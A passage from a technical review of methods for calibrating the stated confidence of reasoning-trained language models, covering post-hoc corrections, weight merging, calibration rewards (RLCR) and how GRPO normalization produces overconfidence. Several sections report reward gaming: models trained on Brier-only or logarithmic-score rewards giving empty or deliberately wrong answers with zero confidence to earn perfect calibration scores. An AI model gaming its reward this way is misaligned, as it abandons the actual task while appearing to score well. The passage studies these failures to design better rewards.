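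A fitted temperature also depends on how hard the problems used to fit it are. Suppose a model always reports 0.9 confidence and is right 75% of the time on hard problems and 90% of the time on easy ones. A temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to 0.75, which is correct for the hard problems but 0.15 too low for the easy ones, where the model was already calibrated.

### Asking the same model in other ways

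Sample agreement gives a more direct test of whether a STaR model's uncertainty has gone, since it needs no labels and no second model. The table sets the AUROC of the yes/no answer beside that of agreement among 30 samples, both from Yeom and colleagues:

| STaR model | AUROC, yes/no answer | AUROC, sample agreement | ECE, sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.491 | 0.664 | 0.092 |
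| Llama-3-3B | 0.562 | 0.617 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.570 | 0.739 | 0.053 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.430 | 0.752 | 0.117 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.765 | 0.771 | 0.123 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.101 |

Sample agreement ranked answers better than the yes/no answer did in all six models, although the difference in Qwen-3-4B was negligible. Llama-3-8B's yes/no answer had an ECE of 0.494, almost ten times that of its sample agreement. The comparison is imperfect because the yes/no figures are for greedy answers to the full MATH test, while the agreement figures are for majority answers to 500 of its problems. Still, the gap in Qwen-3-1.7B is too large for these differences alone to explain. Its samples varied more on problems it got wrong, but its yes/no answer didn't reflect this.

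The drawback is having to generate 30 solutions instead of one. A longer prompt takes less compute. Yeom and colleagues gave the STaR models worked examples of checking and backtracking, a method from Yoon and colleagues. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the prompt raised AUROC from 0.430 to 0.617 and lowered ECE from 0.124 to 0.042. In Qwen-3-4B, it lowered ECE from 0.273 to 0.150 and raised accuracy from 43% to 56%. But it raised Llama-3-3B's ECE from 0.382 to 0.609 and lowered Llama-3-8B's AUROC from 0.570 to 0.415. The prompt changes the solutions as well as the confidence, so these results don't isolate how much information the models had about whether their original answers were correct.

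### Classifiers and probes on RLVR models

With enough graded solutions, one can train a separate model to predict whether a solution is correct. Damani and colleagues trained two kinds of predictor on the outputs of their RLVR models. The larger was a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which read the problem and the solution and predicted whether the answer was right. They trained one version with the logarithmic score and another with the Brier score. The smaller was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations in the RLVR model's final layer and turns it into a probability.

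Each cell below gives AUROC, then ECE. The first two result columns are for the model trained on HotpotQA, and the last two are for the model trained on mathematics.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA | Six other tasks | Mathematics | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.26 | 0.52, 0.49 |
| Probability of answer tokens | 0.72, 0.36 | 0.60, 0.42 | 0.52, 0.26 | 0.52, 0.43 |
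| Classifier, logarithmic score | 0.66, 0.07 | 0.58, 0.24 | 0.78, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.33 |
| Classifier, Brier score | 0.65, 0.09 | 0.60, 0.33 | 0.78, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.53, 0.38 | 0.65, 0.13 | 0.53, 0.30 |

The ECE values within a column are comparable because every method scores the same answers, so accuracy is the same. Comparing ECE between models with different accuracy is often misleading, and *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, 2026) finds that a model with better raw calibration metrics often loses its lead once accuracy is controlled for.

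On HotpotQA, the probe cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.10 but gave little information about which individual answers were correct. Its Brier score was 0.24, and a constant forecast of the model's 63% accuracy would have scored 0.23. The classifiers did only slightly better, at 0.22. On mathematics, the classifiers' predictions were clearly informative, scoring 0.15 compared with 0.20 for a constant forecast.

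On HotpotQA, the model's own answer-token probabilities ranked answers most accurately, but they were far too high on average. Rescaling them with a method like Platt scaling, fitted on a few hundred labelled answers, should lower the ECE and keep the AUROC, though the main comparison doesn't include such a correction.

All the trained predictors did worse on other tasks. They still had a lower ECE than stated confidence, but the classifiers' Brier scores there ranged from 0.27 to 0.34, while a constant forecast would have scored 0.25. A user who knew only the model's average accuracy on those tasks could have done better without them. (Adding a calibration score to the reward during training gave better results on other tasks.)

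Ma and colleagues are more pessimistic about corrections after training. They trained a classifier on the outputs of their GRPO model, and on AIME 2024 it lowered ECE only from 0.370 to 0.363. Over all five mathematics tests, average ECE rose from 0.263 to 0.271 and AUROC fell from 0.749 to 0.575. On the three programming tests, ECE rose slightly and AUROC hardly changed. They conclude that later corrections are ineffective because RLVR "significantly distorts the model's internal representation".

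Their experiment doesn't test that claim. The classifier was a small three-layer network whose only inputs were token log-probabilities, so it had no access to the model's internal representation or the text of the solution. It also ranked mathematics answers much worse than plain sequence probability did. Sequence probability is computed from the same kind of data, so the classifier failed to use information that was available in the model's outputs.

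The choice of training data may have contributed. Ma and colleagues trained the classifier on solutions to DeepScaleR problems, which the GRPO model had already trained on. A model usually does better on problems it has trained on, so the classifier would tend to overestimate its accuracy on new ones. The researchers also labelled each solution with the model's average accuracy on that problem over 20 runs. These labels teach the classifier which problems are hard, but not which solutions to a given problem are wrong.

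The two teams' classifiers differ too much in size and inputs for the weaker result to count against the stronger one. But the success of a 7-billion-parameter classifier doesn't show what information the RLVR model contains about its own mistakes, because a classifier that capable may recognise mistakes that the RLVR model has no internal sign of. The linear probe is better evidence because it uses the RLVR model's own final layer. On mathematics, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the model's stated confidence.

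### Evidence from hidden states

Other researchers have looked for signs of correctness in a network's hidden states, the numbers it computes inside its layers. According to Yeom and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, a 2025 paper by Anqi Zhang and colleagues, found that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but often fail to use this information while writing. For example, they keep reasoning after they have reached a correct answer. This signal of correctness was much weaker in models without reasoning training.

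This counts against the idea that training for reasoning generally erases knowledge of mistakes. Zhang's team suggests that models learn the signal from reasoning that contains both right and wrong steps. If so, RLVR should develop it better than STaR, which discards failed solutions. However, reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in many ways besides the solutions they trained on.

A newer method, BaseCal (Tan, 2026), uses hidden states but needs no labelled answers. It relies on the original model being better calibrated than the post-trained one. A small learned projection maps the post-trained model's final hidden states back to those of the original, and the original model's output layer then converts them into a confidence. Across five datasets and three model families, BaseCal's ECE was on average 42.9% lower than that of the best competing label-free methods.

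This fits the view that post-training changes how a model expresses its uncertainty more than it removes the uncertainty. But lower ECE could also come from a general drop in confidence, so it doesn't show that BaseCal is better at identifying individual mistakes.

A stronger test would fit the same kind of probe to a model before and after RLVR and test both probes on the same solutions. If the AUROC fell, training would have removed information, at least in a form the probe can detect. Damani and colleagues probed only the trained models, so their comparison can show that some information remains but not how much was there before.

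### Merging a model with its earlier self

When the original model was well calibrated, developers can also bring back part of its weights. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged the weights from before and after post-training. In its simplest form, merging computes

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

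where $\theta$ stands for all the weights in the network. Their main results use a variant that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. It requires no further training, only access to both sets of weights.

They tested released chat models, not models trained by STaR or RLVR alone. On GPQA, post-training had raised the average confidence of the Gemma models from around 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy. These are the results of merging Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google:

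| Weight on the post-trained model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Following instructions | Hardest MATH problems | Safety score (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (post-trained) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

The equal mix was more accurate than either parent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and it halved the post-trained model's ECE. Hu and colleagues present such mixes as a way to improve accuracy and calibration together. But the same mix lost 30 points on following instructions and 13 on hard mathematics. Its ECE of 0.265 is also close to the midpoint between the parents, so the mix recovered only about half of the calibration lost in post-training.

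At a weight of 0.9, the model kept nearly all of its skill at mathematics and following instructions, and ECE fell by 0.10. However, its score on avoiding toxic text dropped from 86.4 to 58.2. Hu and colleagues argue that this creates no new public risk because the original model is already available. But a company that serves the merged model to its customers would still lose most of the benefit of the model's safety training.

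Llama-3.1-8B gave better results. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, a weight of 0.9 lowered ECE from 0.198 to 0.074 and raised accuracy from 50.7% to 51.0%.

Merging did little to improve calibration in STaR models. Yeom and colleagues tried merging weights in steps of 0.2 and reported the best result. Qwen-3-4B's ECE fell from 0.273 to 0.240 with merging, to 0.154 with temperature scaling, and to 0.168 with both. Merging raised Qwen-3-8B's ECE from 0.179 to 0.190 and lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points. It changed ECE by 0.005 or less in the three Llama models. The Llama result isn't surprising, because merging can only restore calibration that the original model had, and the original Llama models were about as badly calibrated as their STaR versions.

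### Choosing a correction

A few hundred labelled answers are probably enough to correct the confidence of a model that will keep seeing one kind of problem. Developers who use RLVR already have an answer key, but they should fit the correction to problems held out of training, so that it reflects the model's accuracy on new ones. They should first compare several measures of confidence and rescale the one with the highest AUROC, since rescaling can't improve how well a measure ranks correct answers above wrong ones. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the best measure for HotpotQA was the answer-token probability, but for mathematics only a second model ranked answers well, and running it on every solution takes substantially more compute.

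The choice is harder when the problems change or no labels exist. Sample agreement needs no fitting to a task, but it multiplies the compute needed for each answer and misses mistakes that the model repeats. Merging adds no compute per answer, but the developer still needs test data to pick a good weight and has to check that the model has kept its other skills and its safety training.

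## Adding a calibration score to the reward

Corrections after training leave the reward unchanged, so the model still gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues instead add a calibration score to the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model states its confidence after each answer and is penalized for high confidence in wrong answers and low confidence in correct ones. This removed most of the calibration error in their main experiment with little or no loss of accuracy. But the reward only weakly encourages improvement on problems the model rarely solves, and the standard form of GRPO can reinforce overconfidence even when the reward favors honest confidence.

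### Why honest confidence pays

Under RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

A correct answer with confidence 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence gets −0.81. A wrong answer with confidence 0.1 gets −0.01.

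Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being correct. The expected value of the squared error is $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero if $q=p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best confidence is the true probability. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$. For example, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.16, and one with a 60% chance has 0.36. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be correct and gives that probability as its confidence, as Damani and colleagues prove.

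The second half of this result depends on the correctness term. With the Brier score alone, an honest model earns $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1. It can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues continued training their RLVR model on this reward, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its ECE was also zero.

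If correctness has weight $\lambda$, the honest reward is $\lambda p-p(1-p)$, with slope $\lambda-1+2p$. This slope is never negative if $\lambda$ is at least 1, and RLCR uses $\lambda=1$, the smallest weight that meets this condition.

The shortcut exists only because the model chooses the answer whose correctness it then predicts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate the probability of future events, with the negative Brier score as the whole reward. Their model couldn't choose an easier event to predict, so it needed no separate reward for correctness.

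### Why the logarithmic score can reward wrong answers

One might expect any proper scoring rule to work in place of the Brier score, but the logarithmic score doesn't. With it, the honest reward is $p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$. The table compares this with the other rewards:

| Chance that the answer is correct | Correctness only | RLCR with Brier score | RLCR with logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
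| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0, while one with a 50% chance of being right scores −0.19. To maximize its reward, the model should therefore give a deliberately wrong answer unless its best attempt has at least a 65% chance of being right. Giving correctness a weight of 5 lowers this threshold to about 2%, but no finite weight lowers it to zero, because the slope of the logarithmic term grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero.

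Damani and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw. With the Brier score in the reward, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic score, it answered "−1", which wasn't one of the options, with confidence 0 on nearly every question. This gave it zero accuracy but a perfect ECE and Brier score.

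The same reward worked reasonably well on HotpotQA, where the model reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07. One likely reason for the difference is that the prompt for the artificial task included the option to answer −1 if unsure. On HotpotQA, the model would have had to discover on its own that a deliberately wrong answer earned a higher reward.

### Weak incentives on hard problems

The Brier version has a milder weakness. The slope of $p^2$ is $2p$, so a small increase in $p$ raises the reward less than it would raise a plain reward for correctness when $p$ is below 0.5, and more when $p$ is above 0.5. Raising the success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.10 to the plain reward but only 0.03 to RLCR's. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.10 to the plain reward and 0.17 to RLCR's. The formula therefore suggests that RLCR would make slower progress on hard problems, though Damani and colleagues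 do not claim this.

The effect also appears in the reward for a single solution. At a given confidence $q$, a correct answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one. The difference is 0.1 at a confidence of 0.05 and zero at a confidence of 0, compared with 1 under RLVR. A guess with a 5% chance of success earns at most 0.0025 on average, while "Unknown" with confidence 0 earns 0. If the model states a confidence above twice the true chance, the guess earns less on average than "Unknown".

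*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested this almost directly by training Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The questions were hard, and the model initially answered only about 19% of a validation set correctly. One of the rewards tested in the paper is algebraically the same as RLCR's, and the model trained on it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples.

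They then added a second correctness term, equivalent to setting $\lambda=2$. The honest reward becomes $p+p^2$, with a slope of $1+2p$, so raising $p$ increases the reward at least as much as it does under plain correctness. The best confidence is still $p$. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Accuracy was higher than with the original reward, and the calibration score on the validation set was equally good. Chandak and colleagues also attribute the difference to a lack of reward for correct guesses with low confidence.

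This supports the inference for very hard questions. A user may well prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a 5% chance of being right, but during training, a model that stops guessing also stops finding the occasional correct solution it could learn from.

### RLCR compared with RLVR

Damani and colleagues trained RLCR and RLVR models from the same starting model and on the same problems. This isolates the effect of the new reward better than comparing released models does, although the RLCR models also learned to write an analysis of their uncertainty.

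| Model and training problems | Tested on | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| | Six other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| | Five other tasks | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
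| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| | Six other tasks | 50.8% | 49.3% | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| | Six other tasks | 65.5% | 65.6% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

RLCR had a lower ECE in all eight comparisons. Its accuracy on the training task was 0.2 to 0.9 points lower in all four experiments. The margin of error on HotpotQA is about three points, so none of these accuracy differences is significant on its own. They fit the idea that RLCR learns hard problems more slowly, but they are too small to be good evidence for it.

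A general drop in confidence doesn't fully explain Qwen2.5's improvement. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, better than the 0.24 for a constant forecast of its accuracy. OLMo only matched the constant forecast, at 0.24, and Qwen3-8B did worse, at 0.28. Both models became less confident on HotpotQA but not much better at identifying wrong answers.

RLCR did best when evidence was missing. On the 500 HotpotQA questions from which Damani and colleagues had removed some relevant paragraphs, Qwen2.5's confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.08 under RLCR, compared with 0.50 and 0.54 under RLVR. One question asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, a Lithuanian-born Frenchman, and none of the paragraphs gave it. The RLVR model answered "American". The RLCR model wrote that the paragraphs mentioned him in several French and Italian films but gave no direct information about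 his nationality. It answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4.

Damani and colleagues also tested a simpler way to discourage guessing: a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for saying "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The average reward for answering is $p$, so the model only has to learn whether $p$ is above 0.5. This reward gave the same accuracy as RLCR on HotpotQA, 62.1%, but the model's ECE was 0.31 when the researchers told it to answer every question and state its confidence.

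### Unfamiliar tasks

The average ECE of 0.21 on the six other tasks hides two opposite errors. These are the results for Qwen2.5 trained on HotpotQA:

| Task | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
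| GPQA | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

On SimpleQA the model was still overconfident: its confidence probably averaged about 0.46, but its accuracy was 12%. On CommonsenseQA it was underconfident, with confidence probably averaging near 0.61 and an accuracy of 91%. It reported lower confidence on the harder task, but the difference was much too small. It was calibrated best on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to its accuracy on HotpotQA.

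On all six tasks, AUROC was 0.50 for the RLVR model and higher for RLCR, so RLCR's confidence carries information beyond the tasks it trained on. Its average Brier score was 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would have scored knowing only the average accuracy over the six tasks, but worse than the 0.17 they would have scored knowing the accuracy on each task. RLCR is therefore useful on mixed, unfamiliar questions, though using a few graded answers to estimate accuracy on each kind of task could give a better score. RLCR also did better on these six tasks than the separate classifiers that Damani and colleagues fitted to the RLVR model, though those classifiers ranked answers better on mathematics.

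### How much the written analysis adds

RLCR could owe its calibration to the reward or to the written analysis that comes before the confidence. To separate the two, Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis:

| RLCR model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE | Tokens per HotpotQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 249 |
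| Without analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 | 113 |

Without the analysis, ECE was still far below RLVR's 0.37 and 0.46. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis helped much less, so most of the improvement comes from the reward. A developer who wants short responses can drop the analysis and keep most of the improvement in calibration.

The analysis does contain useful information, at least for small classifiers. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers of three sizes to judge answers from either RLVR outputs or RLCR outputs with the stated confidence removed. The analysis helped the classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the one with 7 billion did about equally well without it. Presumably, the largest classifier could find the same weaknesses from the solution alone.

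On mathematics, the analyses were often generic. To improve them, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 before applying RLCR. This warm-up raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered ECE from 0.10 to 0.08, with accuracy almost unchanged at 72.2%. But on the five other tasks, accuracy fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 47.8% for the original model.

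Damani and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. They added a line to the prompt warning it not to put numbers there on non-mathematical questions, and accuracy rose to 49.8%. The warm-up had therefore done little lasting damage to the model's knowledge, although the problem had at first looked like forgetting.

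The same line raised ECE on those tasks from 0.18 to 0.21 and lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62. Part of the model's apparent skill at judging its answers may have come from the misplaced numbers, which are easy to recognise as mistakes.

### Voting with stated confidence

Better confidence estimates can also improve accuracy when a model answers a question several times. Damani and colleagues sampled solutions from the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA and weighted each solution's vote by its stated confidence. Averaged over seven test sets, this gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote, choosing the single most confident solution, or two methods that used the average token probability instead of stated confidence.

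Weighting had added little for EpiCaR, perhaps because its confidence reflected the difficulty of the problem more than the quality of the solution. RLCR's confidence depends partly on the solution, since it varied noticeably more across 16 solutions to the same problem than across 16 analyses of one fixed solution. Repeated analyses of one solution mostly agree, so averaging their confidences improved the Brier score only modestly.

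The confidences can still contradict each other. If a question has one correct answer, a model shouldn't give one answer a confidence of 0.7 and another 0.6. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's confidences in its different answers usually added up to about 1. On unfamiliar tasks they often added up to more, though the totals were still closer to 1 than the RLVR model's.

### How GRPO can undo a proper score

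The proof for RLCR concerns the expected reward, but GRPO doesn't train on the reward directly. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division can make a model extremely overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

They trained models to predict yes/no outcomes that depend partly on chance. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The first experiment used a very simple model and artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes". For each category, the model learned to report one of 99 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given trait of human cells,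 using results from a real laboratory screen.

| Training algorithm | Artificial data, ECE | Artificial data, AUROC | Gene experiments, ECE | Gene experiments, AUROC | Gene experiments, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

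RLOO compares each sample with the average of the others in its group, and PPO trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy was almost the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

On the artificial data, the model trained with standard GRPO learned to output 0.99 for every category where "yes" was more likely and 0.01 for every other category. In the gene experiment, the standard GRPO model's reward on validation data began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec tested it at the same late point as the other models. A developer watching that reward could have stopped training sooner and kept a better model.

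A small example shows how the division causes this. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the model reports 0.7 in half its samples and 0.9 in the other half. All samples for a question share one outcome, because the event either happens or doesn't. The advantage of reporting 0.9 is then:

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9 | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
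| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.357 | −0.105 | +0.126 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −1.204 | −2.303 | −0.549 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.611 | −0.764 | −0.077 | +0.4 |

Without the division, training correctly discourages 0.9, because the loss when the event doesn't happen is more than four times the gain when it does. The division makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so training favors 0.9 because it scores higher more often than it scores lower. By the same argument, training then favors 0.99 over 0.9.

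The Brier score doesn't prevent this. With it, the true advantage for 0.9 in this example is −0.02, but the advantage after division is again +0.4. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern when they computed advantages for the Brier score, though they didn't train a model with it.

### A target that moves away

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, work out which probability standard GRPO aims for. For a yes/no question and large groups, the target is

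$$\tilde p=\frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1+(1-p)/\sigma_0}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the standard deviation of the model's rewards when the event happens and $\sigma_0$ is the one when it doesn't. (This leaves out the small constant that prevents division by zero.) In the example, $\sigma_1$ is 0.126 and $\sigma_0$ is 0.549, so the target is 0.91 instead of 0.7.

The target also moves as the model learns. If the model's reports cluster closely around some value $m$, any smooth proper scoring rule gives $\sigma_1/\sigma_0=(1-m)/m$, and the formula becomes

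$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}$$

A model that already reports the correct 0.7 therefore has a target of 0.84. Once it reports 0.84, its target rises to 0.93, and so on towards 1. If the true probability is below 0.5, the target moves towards 0 in the same way. This matches the extreme reports in the artificial experiment.

Ye and colleagues show that with more than two possible outcomes, the division can also make a forecast too cautious or move probability between outcomes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search news articles and forecast real events, with and without the division and under both Brier and logarithmic rewards. Compared with the runs without the division, the runs with it got steadily worse on both scores during training, while accuracy stayed similar. Most of the damage was to calibration rather than to the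 model's ability to separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones, and the miscalibration in these runs was overconfidence.

Rewarding the Brier score without the division worked well. On 230 events from March to May 2026, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% and the Brier score, which here sums the error over all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Some of the improvement came from finding better articles. But when Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was still about 0.06 lower, so most of the improvement came from how the model turned evidence into probabilities.

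### Whether the bias affects RLCR

RLCR avoids the problem because Damani and colleagues leave out the division. They follow Turtel and colleagues in this, and suggest that leaving it out might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration. Chandak and colleagues also leave it out. The good results of these methods therefore don't show that a calibration reward would work in standard GRPO.

Even with the division by the standard deviation, the bias wouldn't fully carry over to RLCR, because each solution there has its own outcome. Suppose a model solves a problem in 70% of its attempts, can't tell which attempts are right, and states 0.7 or 0.9 at random. A large group contains both right and wrong solutions, so the same standard deviation divides the gains and the losses. The division changes the advantage of stating 0.9 from −0.02 to −0.03, so training still discourages it.

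The bias returns when all the solutions to a problem reach the same answer. Suppose a model attempts each of ten similar problems many times, never varies its answer to a given problem, and is right on seven of them. The solutions to each problem are all right or all wrong, just as forecasts of one event share its outcome. With the division, stating 0.9 again has an average advantage of +0.4. This is an inference, since none of these teams trained RLCR with the division. If it is right, the bias would be worst in models whose answers training has already made less varied, where checking whether samples agree can't reveal the mistakes either.

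Leaving out the division makes updates smaller on hard problems, where RLCR's rewards for correct and wrong solutions differ little. If a model states a calibrated confidence of 0.05, a rare correct solution earns only 0.1 more than a wrong one, a difference the division would have enlarged. The extra correctness term that Chandak and colleagues use raises this difference to 1.1 without changing which stated confidence earns the highest expected reward.

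## Training the answer and the confidence separately

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, rewarding calibration as well as correctness (RLCR) lowered accuracy on the training task by less than a point. Ma and colleagues report that RLCR lowered accuracy more on competition mathematics and programming. They attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration, and propose separate rewards for the answer and the confidence, which worked well in their experiments. However, their proof of the conflict leaves out a term, and including it reverses the conclusion. When another team re-ran RLCR with longer responses, it did not lower accuracy.

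### How much accuracy RLCR costs

Ma and colleagues trained three models on the same mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with RLCR. Each cell gives accuracy under GRPO, then under RLCR:

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% → 90.2% | 95.0% → 92.6% | 36.3% → 28.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0% → 75.0% | 76.7% → 71.7% | 13.3% → 10.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9% → 60.5% | 70.0% → 63.3% | 11.5% → 10.7% |
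| AIME 2024 | 40.0% → 32.8% | 41.6% → 38.3% | 5.0% → 3.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% → 24.1% | 38.3% → 33.3% | 4.4% → 0.0% |

In Qwen3-8B, RLCR beat GRPO on the three tests where both models solved more than half the problems, and lost on the two where they solved fewer than half. This fits RLCR's reward, which gives a weak incentive to improve when the success rate is below 50% and a strong one when it is above. Llama solved fewer than half the problems on every test, and RLCR did worse than GRPO on all five. The programming results also fit, since RLCR lost 5.3 and 3.0 points on the two hard LiveCodeBench sets but only 1.3 on the much easier HumanEval+.

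Qwen3-14B lost 5 to 7 points on the AMC tests even though it solved most of those problems, so hard problems explain only part of the difference from Damani and colleagues' results. The prompt may explain some of the rest, because asking a model to state its confidence lowers accuracy. The GRPO scores for Qwen3-8B come from a prompt that asks for confidence, as RLCR's does, but Ma and colleagues don't say which prompt they used for the other two models' GRPO scores.

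The AIME results are also noisy. Qwen3-8B's 7.2-point gap on AIME 2024 is about two problems out of 30, well within the variation between random seeds that Robert and Qader describe. Llama's drop of more than 35 problems on MATH-500 is better evidence of a real loss.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also compared RLCR with RLVR on Qwen3-8B, using training problems from the same collection, but found no such loss. RLCR scored 59.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.9% for RLVR, and the two were within half a point of each other on AIME 2025 and 2026. Over eight mathematics tests, RLCR averaged 65.3% and RLVR 64.2%. These AIME scores are more precise than those of Ma and colleagues, who sampled four solutions per problem instead of 32.

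Two differences in training could explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per response, while Ma and colleagues allowed 3,000. With the longer limit, the untrained model solved 48% of AIME 2024 instead of 26%, so fewer training problems were probably hard for it. Wang and colleagues also trained RLCR only on problems that the model solved in some attempts but not all. Every group of solutions therefore contained a correct one to learn from, which makes the model less likely to learn to give up and report low confidence.

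Both differences are consistent with accuracy falling mainly when correct solutions are rare. But RLCR also kept its accuracy on AIME 2025 and 2026, where the trained models still solved fewer than half the problems, so rewarding calibration evidently doesn't have to reduce accuracy, even on hard tests.

### Separate rewards for separate tokens

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response. A wrong solution gets a higher reward if it ends with a confidence of 0.1 than if it ends with 0.9, and the higher reward also applies to the tokens of its faulty reasoning. Ma and colleagues designed decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO) to prevent this.

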